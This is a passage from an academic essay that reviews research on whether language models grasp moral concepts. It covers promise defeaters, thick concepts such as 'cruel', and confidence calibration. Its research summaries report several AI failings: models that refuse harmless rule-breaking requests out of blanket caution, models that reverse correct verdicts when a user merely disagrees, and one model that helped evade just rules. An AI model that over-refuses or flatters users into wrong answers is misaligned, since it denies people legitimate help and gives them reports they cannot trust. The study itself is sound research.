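The cyclist and the threat lead to the same verdict, but for different reasons. As a rough formula, staying away is wrong when

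d × k × p > r,

where p is the force a promise normally has, k is how far other facts strengthen or weaken it, r is the force of the reasons on the other side, and d is 1 unless something disables the promise, when it is 0. If Paul's need grows, k rises, and at some point it may outweigh a cyclist's sprained wrist. It can never revive a promise that Paul extorted, although his need might be a separate reason to help him. Dancy would deny that reasons have fixed weights that we could put into such a formula. But a tester needs only the weaker point that outweighing and disabling facts respond differently to further changes. A model that excuses Maya in both cases should also see that she owes Paul an explanation in only one of them.

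A model could learn by rote that emergencies and threats excuse people, since many texts mention them. But the number of possible defeaters is unlimited, and most don't appear in any text. Suppose everyone in Maya's town knows that anything people say while wearing a mask at the winter festival is part of a game. If she made her promise while wearing a mask there, she isn't bound by it. In the matched control, people wear the same masks but mean what they say. A model that is only skilled with moral vocabulary should have trouble telling these two cases apart.

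The useful score is therefore a difference:

R = P(verdict changes | real defeater) − P(verdict changes | matched control).

A model that never changes its verdict scores 0, and so does one that accepts every excuse. The settled versions of Libert and colleagues' agent scenarios test only for the first failure, and the experiments with sad stories test only for the second.

### Early tests

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short cases. In each, the question is whether someone may break a rule against cutting in line, damaging a neighbor's property or "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. Americans who took part in the underlying studies supplied the answers. About 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first at a deli, while 5 percent would let a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours skip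 an airport line. The traveler's case is a good control because the excuse sounds like a reason but is a weak one.

The researchers invented the pool rule for the test. In some versions it protects children's art from splashes, and in others it protects an art class from noise. One girl is so small that her jump makes hardly any noise, though it still makes a big splash. A judge has to know the rule's purpose to decide whether her size justifies an exception. It does if the rule is meant to prevent noise, but not if it is meant to keep the art dry. In the splash version, only 32 percent of people would let her jump.

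The main model was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The F1 scores below range from 0 to 100 and average over "yes" and "no" answers, so a model cannot score well by forbidding everything.

| | F1, all cases | Accuracy, all cases | F1, pool rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 46 | 61% | 33 |
| Random answers | 49 | 49% | 48 |
| InstructGPT | 54 | 64% | 50 |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 64 | 66% | 54 |

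Nearly all of InstructGPT's errors were cases where it refused an exception that people allowed. In 79 percent of cases, its explanation quoted the rule and left out the new facts. The guiding questions, which had it consider the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before giving a verdict, helped mostly in the cases about waiting in line. But when Jin and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT could tell if an act went against a rule's purpose, it scored below random guessing (37 against 42). Recognizing a disabling fact in a new case requires that ability, so these results are fairly good evidence that InstructGPT did not grasp why the rules held.

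A judge who knows which facts could matter can also ask for them. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a system to do this with the help of Delphi, a model that had learned from 1.7 million human moral judgments. Told that someone offered a cup of coffee, the system should ask who received it, because a colleague and a toddler call for different verdicts. It began from a collection of 33,000 questions that people had written. It then practiced on its own, while a second model invented one answer to each question that would improve Delphi's opinion of the act and one that would worsen it. The reward was

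r = JSD(P_worse ‖ P_better),

the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart Delphi's two sets of probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good" were.

People then judged whether they could think of one answer to each question that would support their verdict and another that would reverse it. The system's questions scored 0.44 on this measure, a modest gain over the 0.37 for simply asking "why", which requires no understanding of the case. A rival method wrote many questions and kept the one whose answers changed Delphi's judgments most. Its answers reversed Delphi's verdict more often (33 percent of the time, against 25 percent for the system), but its questions scored only 0.35 on the human measure. The information that changed Delphi's verdicts was evidently somewhat different from what would change a person's.

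*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest collection of this kind, with 115,000 everyday actions and 578,000 contexts that make them more or less acceptable, each with a short explanation. For example, setting a fire is fine at a barbecue, worse in a field of dry grass and worse still as revenge. GPT-3 generated the first examples, a smaller model trained on them generated more, and a filter trained on human ratings removed the bad ones before the next round. People judged 85.9 percent of a sample of the final contexts valid.

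A model that can write "in a field of dry grass" and explain the danger has some of the abilities needed to understand defeaters. But the task was to produce facts that matter, and every context in the collection either raises or lowers an act's acceptability, so the collection doesn't test whether a model would keep its verdict when a fact only sounds important. The small model also outscored GPT-4 on an automatic measure of validity, but the scores came from the same filter that had selected the small model's training examples, which biases the comparison in the small model's favor.

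### Rules that have lost their claim

Recent models do much better than InstructGPT at noticing that a rule may not apply. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help with breaking rules. In some, the rule was just and fairly applied. In the others, the rule had a defect or the user had a strong reason to break it. This second group falls into four families that roughly match the distinctions above. For example, a rule is disabled if the authority had no right to make it, and outweighed if the user urgently needs to break it.

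Across 18 model setups, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, responses discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5 percent of the defective cases and 4.5 percent of the controls. They gave usable help in 24.6 percent of the defective cases and 4.2 percent of the controls. The gap in discussion suggests that the models could tell the two kinds of case apart. That gap is probably too large, because human reviewers found that the grading model counted too many responses as discussion. A response also counted as discussing the defect even if it concluded that the rule was binding.

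The second gap is harder to read as evidence about concepts, because a model could judge a rule unjust and still refuse to help someone evade it, as a lawyer might. Many of the requests also called for information that other people could use to do harm. Models still refused 59.6 percent of the requests that didn't, which Pattison and colleagues attribute to safety training that treats all rule-breaking alike. Grok 4 helped most often, in 58 percent of the defective cases, but it also helped people evade a third of the just rules. The researchers didn't ask the models for a verdict on the rule, so we can't tell whether a model that refused had failed to see the defect or had seen it and refused anyway.

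*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* collected choices between two actions in dilemmas where one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. It then added context that made the benefits explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the strangers the decision-maker's family. Most of the resulting shifts made the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models but the smallest effect (8 points) on the 132 people surveyed, who responded most to family ties (12 points).

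Only the family version clearly adds a new reason. The hostages were already in danger, and their "terrified screams" add little that the original story hadn't implied. So a model could shift in all three versions because it was weighing reasons, or because any sentence favoring an option makes it more likely to choose that option. Everyday stories raise the same problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added lines in which narrators condemned or defended themselves, and note that such lines mix new moral evidence with rhetoric. For example, a narrator's admission that "I do this all the time" is relevant to the quarrel, but "I feel awful about it" may not be.

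### When the only new fact is that the user objects

A user who says "I think you're wrong" gives no new information about Maya or Paul. If the model then reverses its verdict, it has treated the objection as a defeater. Researchers call the tendency to give way to users *sycophancy*.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often eleven recent models reversed their verdicts on 240 short moral stories. After a model gave its verdict, the user replied with one line and asked again. The control omitted that line and kept everything else, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. The table shows how many percentage points the line added to the reversal rate.

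| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer, giving no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict under either kind of pressure. A model's response to one kind barely predicted its response to the other, so a single sycophancy score would be misleading.

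One could defend the models that changed their verdicts, because another person's opinion can be evidence that we have misjudged an act, even though it can't make the act wrong. Suppose a user is three times as likely to offer a confident opinion when it is correct as when it is mistaken. A judge who was evenly split should then side with the user, with 75 percent confidence. A judge who was 99 percent sure of the opposite verdict should drop only to 97 percent and keep it.

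Some of the results fit this. The effects were several times larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were already divided, and Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its verdict 92 points more often on the ten most evenly divided. But on stories where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed, the same line still raised its reversal rate by 17.5 points. In one of these stories, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 had called this acceptable every time, but it called it wrong after the user expressed fairly confident disagreement, a reversal that one stranger's opinion can't plausibly justify.

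Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models arguments as well as opinions. The models answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm. When given an argument for a position one or two steps from their own, they moved 30 to 50 percent of the way toward it, compared with 7 to 24 percent when the position was four or more steps away. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of this gap. Resisting distant views may be sensible, since a larger change of mind needs a better argument, but it could also keep a model from responding to a good one.

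Wang and Koch found clearer evidence of a problem in another experiment, where they falsely told models that a position the models had not favored was their own earlier answer. GPT-4o then preferred that position in 91 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent when the researchers attributed it to another AI, even though the reasons for and against breaking the promise were the same. The gap was only 5 percentage points in GPT-5.4, so this weakness seems to have shrunk.

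A model should accept good corrections and resist bad ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested both in nine older models by telling them that experts or most people favored a certain answer. On factual questions, models were more likely to follow these hints toward the correct answer than away from it, by an average ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so models followed the hints almost equally in both directions, which Kim and Flanigan call direction-blindness.

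But before any hint, the models had agreed with the moral answer key only 50.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the key, the answers marked right and those marked wrong contain the same mix of easy and hard cases, and we would expect the model to abandon both equally often. So the ratio near 1 doesn't establish that the models couldn't tell good moral advice from bad. The test may simply have failed to bring out that ability.

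Telling a model not to be sycophantic isn't a reliable fix. *SWAYed by False Premises* reports that this instruction made Llama agree with users more, while two Claude models overcorrected and disagreed more than they had without it. In both cases the verdict still depended on the user's stance.

### Is it only manners?

Chatbot training rewards agreeable answers, so a model that gives way may understand the case and just be giving the polite answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* found that models softened or withheld criticism when answering the person concerned, though they had expressed it when judging the same conduct independently. This suggests that a model can recognize a fault even when it doesn't mention it.

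Arithmetic is a useful comparison because we know which answers are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its answers to arithmetic problems about 70 percentage points more often when a user confidently disagreed, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than incorrect ones. Its deference isn't confined to morality, so its moral reversals are weak evidence about its moral concepts in particular. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to the same pressure by redoing the calculation, and usually ended up with the right answer. A challenge can be a good reason to check one's work, and some moral reversals may also come from reconsidering the question.

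GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash fit the reply less well. Both gave way easily on moral questions but barely moved on arithmetic, so they can keep to an answer when a user disagrees. Their training may have taught them that it is rude to insist on a moral opinion but not on a sum, or their moral views may be less definite. Huang and Zhang's results are compatible with both explanations.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how often models abandon a verdict when a user disagrees. They tested 741 snapshots of open models, taken along 30 training paths from 10 model families, and wrote the first verdict for the model themselves. In one story, a narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend *because* the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. On most paths, models already gave way before the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so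 manners learned from being trained to please people may not be the whole explanation. The chatbot stage raised or lowered how often models gave way only moderately, but it largely determined which cases they gave way on. On the peanut story, disagreement raised one chatbot's chance of abandoning the verdict from 12 to 94 percent.

This weakens the idea that training for politeness causes the model to back down, but not the broader idea that it is following social habits. People often back down in written conversations, and a text predictor will learn to do the same. On one training path, backing down became much more common when developers added examples of instructions and answers to the training text. A model might still represent the act as wrong while predicting what an accommodating speaker would say.

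The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence against the reply that they know better and give way out of politeness. If that were so, their reasoning should often reach the right verdict before they give the wrong answer. In cases where models abandoned a correct answer, Kim and Flanigan found this pattern in 35 percent of factual cases but only 16 percent of moral ones. In 82 percent of the moral cases, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, which argued for the wrong answer. The evidence is limited, since it comes from older models, relies on a doubtful answer key, and uses written reasoning that may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if the models were only being polite.

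A tester could separate the effect of a new fact from the effect of the user's wishes by making the two conflict. Suppose one user wants Maya condemned but mentions that Paul had threatened her to get the promise. Another wants her excused but offers only the fact that the morning was cloudy. A model that responds to reasons should excuse her in the first conversation and blame her in the second, while one that responds to the user's wishes will do the reverse. The tester could then ask the model for a private note to a mediator. Politeness would be a good explanation for a wrong verdict in the conversation if the model wrote the right one in the note, but not if it repeated the mistake there and applied it to the next broken promise too.

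## Do a model's judgments of "cruel" and "brave" fit its judgments of "wrong" and "right"?

Suppose Maya knew that Paul had no other helper and still didn't turn up. People would say she acted wrongly, and many would add that she was selfish. If they then learned about the injured cyclist, they would take back both judgments. "Selfish" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and someone who took back "wrong" but kept "selfish" would need to explain why. A tester can therefore ask a model for both kinds of judgment about the same case and check whether they fit. Whether they fit depends on how thick concepts combine description and evaluation, which philosophers dispute.

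### Can "cruel" be split into parts?

The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that whether such a concept applies depends on how the world is, and that these concepts often give people reasons to act. For example, whether a remark was cruel depends on what the speaker said and to whom, and its cruelty is normally a reason not to say it.

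Many philosophers think a thick concept splits into a description and an evaluation. The simplest version of this view, on which "selfish" means "puts oneself first, and is bad", fails because it is often fine to put oneself first. On Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's subtler analysis of courage, a courageous act is good because the person accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm. Applying this analysis requires deciding which goals are good.

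Williams and John McDowell hold that thick concepts cannot be split into a description and an evaluation. McDowell imagines an outsider who has no sense of why a community values or condemns what it does. If "lewd" were only a description with disapproval attached, the outsider could learn the description and predict which new acts the community would call lewd. McDowell thinks this is impossible, because the outsider might learn that the word goes with open sexual display and still not know what the community would say about a nude statue. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that philosophers who think thick concepts can't be split must also accept that evaluative concepts are "shapeless". Cruel acts, for example, would have nothing in common that we could state without evaluative words. But McDowell's argument doesn't refute every analysis that splits the concept. Elstein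 and Hurka can agree that the outsider would fail, since their analysis also requires judgments about what is good.

Pekka Väyrynen thinks that the evaluation need not be part of the word's meaning. On this view, as described in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021), calling Tom rude suggests disapproval much as "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that some are left. Part of the evidence is that people who reject traditional sexual morality avoid the word "chaste" even in questions such as "Is Isolde chaste?", which don't assert that she is. If the praise were simply part of what "Isolde is chaste" states, the question shouldn't convey it. *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* defends this kind of view and acknowledges that it is a minority view.

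These theories lead us to expect different things of a competent speaker:

- If the evaluation is part of the meaning, a speaker who calls an act cruel and denies that it was bad in any way has contradicted himself. This holds whether or not the concept can be split.
- If McDowell is right, correct use in new cases also requires seeing the concept's evaluative point.
- If Väyrynen is right, a speaker can call an act cruel and withhold the disapproval without misusing the word, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of misunderstanding.

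Applying "cruel" correctly to unfamiliar cases may not show that a model has the thick concept. McDowell's view implies that the model would have to see the concept's point to do this, but a model has read countless evaluations by insiders, which McDowell's outsider has not. It might predict what insiders would say by imitating those evaluations, without seeing why anyone makes them.

Williams also imagined a society whose members use only thick concepts and have never asked whether anything is good or bad in general. If such a society is possible, a model could fully possess *cruel* without possessing *wrong*. Many philosophers think such a society is impossible because, in their view, nobody could grasp *cruel* without grasping *bad*.

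### Which combinations fit together?

"Cruel" normally supports "bad in some respect", which is much weaker than "wrong all things considered". Imagine a kidnapper holding two children in a house. A police negotiator taunts him about his dead mother, and he stays on the phone, weeping, while officers get the children out through a back window. We can say without contradiction that the taunt was cruel and that she was right to make it. If the evaluation belongs to the meaning, then

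cruel(x) → bad in some respect(x),

but it does not follow that x is wrong.

| Judgment with a thick word | Judgment with a thin word | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The taunt was cruel | She was right to make it | Yes, the rescue outweighed the cruelty |
| The taunt was cruel | It was not bad in any way | No, unless the evaluation lies outside the meaning |
| The taunt was not cruel, since she had to make it | She was right to make it | Yes, on a narrower use of "cruel" |
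| The taunt was not cruel | It was wrong, purely because it was cruel | No, on any theory |
| Forging the will was not cruel | It was wrong | Yes, acts can be wrong in other ways |
| The bank robber was brave | The robbery was wrong | Yes, for those who call robbers brave |

On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, a robber who risks his life for stolen money isn't courageous, because the money is not a good that outweighs the danger. Many speakers would call him brave anyway, so a tester should accept either answer. Thick words can also switch between praise and criticism. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to entertain guests. A tester who assumed that each word always carries the same evaluation would mark some good answers wrong.

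### What people say about cancelled evaluations

Willemsen and Reuter tested the connection on people with a method from linguistics. Speakers can cancel something their sentence only suggests without contradicting themselves. For example, someone can say she ate some of the cookies, then add that she may have eaten them all. But cancelling part of what the words mean sounds contradictory, as when someone calls a thing a couch but denies saying that it is furniture.

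The thick sentences followed the same pattern. One example was "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." Another set described Amy's behavior instead of her character. The analysis covered 779 English speakers. Each participant saw only one type of sentence and rated from 1 to 9 whether the person saying it contradicted herself.

| What the speaker cancels | Average rating |
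|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that the words usually carry, as with "some" | 3.04 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word, such as "friendly" | 5.98 (behavior), 6.22 (character) |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, such as "rude" | 7.29 (behavior), 7.21 (character) |
| Part of a word's meaning, as with "couch" | 7.33 |

For behavior, "cruel" averaged 8.05, about the same as "couch" at 8.07, while "courageous" averaged only 5.38 and "honest" 5.12. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favor the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning, though neither theory's predictions held exactly. The results count against the idea that "cruel" merely suggests disapproval, as "some" suggests "not all". They don't rule out every theory that puts the evaluation outside the main content, because some background implications are also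 hard to cancel.

It is harder to explain why people find the praise in positive words easier to cancel than the criticism in negative ones. People may think of someone who is honest to a fault, so that cancelling the praise makes sense, whereas it is hard to imagine being cruel to just the right degree. But this explanation fits behavior better than character, and the difference appeared for both. People may also be stricter with negative words because insults do more damage. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* that positive words have a second, deflated use in which the speaker stays neutral. The same difference appears between "good" and "bad". Since "good" is surely evaluative if any word is, an evaluation that people find easy to cancel may still be part of a word's meaning.

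The difference between positive and negative thick terms may not be general, either. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) found no reliable difference in a study of English, Dutch and Italian. Until researchers resolve this, it would be unfair to penalize a model for accepting "brave, but I'm not saying anything positive", because many people accept it too.

No published experiment seems to have given language models this test with thick words. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, which tested models on 271 ordinary suggestions that a speaker makes and then cancels. They counted a cancellation as recognized if the model's probability for the suggested belief fell. On examples from real conversations, the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, recognized 84 percent of cancellations,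 and people recognized 92 percent. Adding an explicit denial like "I'm not saying that" raised models' scores, but usually not to 100 percent.

So if a model mishandled "rude, but I am not saying something negative", it might have trouble with cancellation rather than with rudeness. A tester would need the sentences about cookies and couches as controls. The tester should also check how the model answers when the relevant sentence is missing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B identified what "some" suggested in every item even when Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the sentence containing it. A model might similarly answer that cruelty is bad without using the description of the cruel act.

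### Do general values predict verdicts on cases?

An earlier and better-known comparison, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), used general values instead of thick words. It gave models two questionnaires based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into groups such as care, fairness and loyalty. One asks which concerns matter to right and wrong in general, and the other asks about short descriptions of particular violations. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave valid results. Both models were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but their general values barely predicted their judgments of the particular cases.

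Part of this result may be statistical, rather than a sign that the models were "hypocrites" who professed values they didn't apply. Researchers can test whether one set of answers predicts another only if both vary, and Claude often gave the same answer every time. If a model always rated loyalty as very important and always condemned a betrayal severely, its values and verdicts would fit perfectly, but a regression would find no relationship between them. Someone can also consistently think that loyalty seldom matters and that one particular betrayal was appalling. The study is therefore weak evidence that either model lacked moral concepts, and both models are now old.

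*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) connects trait words with choices more directly. People and models ranked five responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas. The researchers also ordered each dilemma's responses by how well they expressed courage, and did the same for justice, truthfulness, temperance and practical wisdom. They kept an ordering only if at least 95 percent of more than 100 respondents confirmed it. A model's courage score measures how closely its rankings match the courage orderings.

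The score shows whether a model prefers responses that people call courageous, but not whether the model would call them courageous. A cautious model might rank the bravest response last even if it could identify it as the bravest. Researchers could test this by also asking each model to order the responses by courage, and then asking which response is right and whether the bravest one is good in any respect. Asking models to rank values against one another, without cases, could not provide this information.

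Conflicts between virtues also need careful scoring. The high contradiction rates in *Incoherent by Design?* came from three fairly small models, which answered sets of three questions about the same scenario that varied in the moral tension they brought out. Gemini-based programs and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements and checked each pair for contradictions. If a model calls a lie kind in one answer and dishonest in another, the answers are compatible, because each supports only a judgment that the lie was good or bad in one respect. They conflict only if the model also calls the lie right, all things considered, in one answer and wrong in the other. Leaving "in some respect" out of the translation would add contradictions that weren't in the answers.

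### Could word association produce the same agreement?

Writers often use "cruel" and "wrong" about the same acts, so a text predictor can learn that one makes the other more likely. Its answers could then be consistent for nearly every cruel act, even if it never considered why cruelty counts against an act. Suppose a test contains 50 cruel acts, 45 of them wrong. A model that called all 50 cruel, and answered "wrong" whenever it had answered "cruel", would be right on 90 percent of them. It would miss the five acts that are cruel but not wrong, which are the cases that can show whether it relies only on the association between the words.

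Word statistics also carry a good deal of information about evaluation. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, use modifiers such as "truly" and "really" to distinguish evaluative adjectives like "courageous" from descriptive ones like "narrow". *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that a word's emotional tone and the words that appear near it in large collections of text both reliably predict how easily people can cancel its evaluation. A program that only counted words might therefore roughly reproduce Willemsen and Reuter's results. If so, even a close match between a model's ratings and people's on the cancellation test would be poor evidence on its own that the model grasps the concepts.

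*Thickness is more than affective valence* found that people respond differently to thick words than to descriptive words that are about as pleasant or unpleasant, so emotional tone alone doesn't explain the difference. But a language model learns far more about a word than its tone, and the finding doesn't rule out that richer associations explain the model's judgments.

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models arranged 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions of their own choosing. Several sorted the concepts by tone, into positive and negative, but no two models chose the same scheme. These differences are little evidence of whether the models grasp the concepts, because philosophers given the same open-ended task would probably disagree as well.

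Small changes that reverse the meaning of a case are more revealing. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed a few words or a single letter in each of 30 published moral scenarios. In one, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". In another, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average moral rating of 2.56. When "things for themselves" became "food for their children", the average fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely moved, from 3.70 to 3.81. It seems to have responded to the praise that paying debts usually gets and overlooked the children's need for food. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones may do much better.

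The same method could separate the two explanations of agreement between "cruel" and "wrong". In a second version of the kidnapping, the negotiator already knows that the children are safe and taunts the man anyway. A judge with both concepts should now call the taunt wrong. In both versions, a judge who calls the taunt cruel should also say that it was bad in at least one respect. A model that relied on the association between the words would tend to give the same pair of answers for both versions, much as the word "must" alone led some models to report a duty.

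A tester should also describe cruelty in cheerful words. For example, every year a man sends his neighbor a bright birthday card for her dead son, with balloons on it, because he enjoys hearing her cry. In the matched version, he sends the same card because she has told him it means a lot to her that someone remembers. She cries in both versions, but the man is cruel only in the first.

Testing a model with an invented thick word would remove most of the help that its training text provides. Suppose islanders call a wife "tarrish", as a serious reproach, if she outshines her husband in company. A model is given descriptions of several tarrish wives, and then of a new wife who corrects her husband's arithmetic in front of guests. It should predict that the islanders will call her tarrish, and it can consistently add that she did nothing wrong. If it condemns her, it may have learned only that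 reproachful words go with "wrong". Another wife corrects her husband just as bluntly in front of guests, but he had asked her to, as part of a joke they planned together. To predict what the islanders would say about her, the model has to work out why they think being tarrish is so bad.

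## Should grasp show itself in firm verdicts or in measured uncertainty?

Most people will say at once that it is wrong to humiliate a waiter for fun, but many will hesitate when asked whether a son may help his dying mother end her life, as she has begged him to. Both reactions seem compatible with understanding "wrong". A tester could therefore record how sure a model is as well as which verdict it gives, but would first need to know how sure someone who fully grasps the concept ought to be.

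On one view, if a moral concept determines which acts are wrong, anyone who fully grasps it should be able to work out a firm verdict. Hesitation would then show a gap in understanding, like that of Burge's speaker who doesn't know whether contracts must be in writing. On the other view, confidence should depend on the case, so a good judge is firm when the case is clear and uncertain when it is vague or hard.

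Bealer's requirement that intuitions follow the "contour of vagueness" allows both firm verdicts and measured uncertainty. He also allows that trying to settle a question may end in finding that it has no definite answer. A judge who fully possesses the concept of cruelty might then be unsure whether a remark was cruel but quite sure that it was a borderline case.

### Truths that should leave no doubt

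Some moral claims seem to call for firmness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, list ten, including that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy. By "wrong" they mean only that something counts against the act. They hold that these claims are conceptual truths for beings like us in a world like ours. In their view, a set of norms without them would not be a morality, and people who understand the words are bewildered when someone denies the claims.

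On Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view, a person who rejects a fixed point has a "conceptual deficiency". The term covers someone who lacks the concept of wrongness, doesn't see that it applies to a plain case, or exempts acts against a conquered enemy. It also covers someone who understands the concept well but refuses to apply it because a philosophical argument has impressed them.

Critics have focused on this last kind of person, especially error theorists, philosophers who think that nothing is wrong because there is no property of wrongness. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, points out that error theorists agree with their opponents about what moral words mean but disagree about what exists. It is therefore hard to see what error theorists have failed to understand.

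Evers and Streumer (2016) make the objection more precise with a comparison in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* A Christian might think that no faith counts as Christianity unless it holds that God rewards benevolence. That would not make "God rewards benevolence" a conceptual truth, since understanding the words doesn't guarantee that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Likewise, the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that if anything is wrong, killing people for recreation is, and error theorists can accept that conditional.

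Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that wrongness, unlike God, requires nothing of the world beyond acts such as recreational killing. Evers and Streumer answer that someone with a reversed concept, "wrong-anti", could then claim the same status for "It is wrong-anti to stop people from killing for recreation", and that nothing would favor our concept over theirs.

A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides accept the conditional version. The tester can ask, "If anything is wrong, is it wrong to humiliate someone simply for pleasure?" A model that is unsure about this has a problem that no error theory explains. A firm yes is much weaker evidence of grasp than uncertainty is of its absence, since nearly everything people have written on the subject supports that answer. The fixed points support firmness only about themselves, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau allow that a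 moral system may have "pockets of indeterminacy" elsewhere.

### Four reasons for an uncertain answer

Suppose Dana works in a care home, and a model gives uncertain answers about what she did. There are at least four possible reasons:

- Dana teased a resident about his singing, and it is *vague* whether the teasing was cruel.
- Dana locked a resident's door at night, and the story leaves out a *fact* that matters, such as whether the resident asked her to.
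- Dana helped a resident who wanted to die, and informed people *disagree* about whether that is wrong.
- The software picks words partly at *random*, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

These can look alike in a single answer, but they should differ when a tester repeats the question, asks how confident the model is, and lets it ask questions of its own.

| Reason | Repeated answers | Stated confidence | Questions the model asks |
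|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Divided near the boundary, and less so as the teasing becomes milder or harsher | Low that it was cruel, but possibly high that it is a borderline case | Few about facts, perhaps one about how strictly to use "cruel" |
| Missing fact | Divided, or "it depends" every time | Low until the fact arrives, then high | About that fact |
| Disagreement | Divided, or one steady verdict that grants the other side's reasons | Middling, and more facts raise it little | About how to weigh the considerations |
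| Random sampling | Opposite verdicts, which disappear if the software always picks the likeliest word | Possibly high for both verdicts | None that bear on the verdict |

Random sampling overlaps with the other three causes of mixed verdicts, because it produces them only if the model's probabilities are already divided. The telltale sign is that one run produces a confident argument for one verdict and the next an equally confident argument for the other. An early random word can commit the model to one side, which the rest of the answer then supports.

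Wording is another source of mixed answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, separated it from uncertainty about the case by asking each question in six forms. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of runs in which the model picks a given action. H is 0 if the model always makes the same choice, 0.72 if it divides 80 to 20, and 1 if it divides evenly. Let pₖ be the share under form k, and p̄ the average over all K forms. Their measures then fit together as

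H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + J,

where the first term on the right is the average uncertainty within a form, and J measures how far the forms disagree. Take two models that each choose an action in half of all runs. If the first divides evenly under every form, its total of 1 comes entirely from the first term. If the second always chooses the action under three forms and never under the other three, its total also equals 1, but all of it comes from J. Only the first behaves like a judge who finds the case open. Entropy still cannot tell us *why* the case seems open, so the tester also needs the last two columns of the table.

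### Scoring confidence without an answer key

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. To check a judge's moral calibration in the same way, we would need to know which acts were wrong, and there is no agreed list for contested cases. Researchers usually use people's opinions instead, so the calibration score depends heavily on how they use those opinions.

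Consider the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

B = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability that the act was wrong, and o is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better. Suppose a woman skips her sister's wedding to go on a long-planned trip, and 60 of 100 people say this was wrong. One model says "wrong" with 90 percent confidence and another with 60 percent.

If the majority view is the standard, then o = 1. The confident model scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the cautious one (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the standard is the full spread of opinion, we score the model against each of the 100 people and take the average. With q as the share who say "wrong", this is

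q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The confident model now scores 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 and the cautious one 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, so the cautious one wins.

| Standard | 90% confident | 60% confident | Confidence with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 0.01 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Full spread of opinion | 0.33 | 0.24 | 60% |
| The truth, if the majority is right | 0.01 | 0.16 | 100% |
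| The truth, if the majority is mistaken | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0% |

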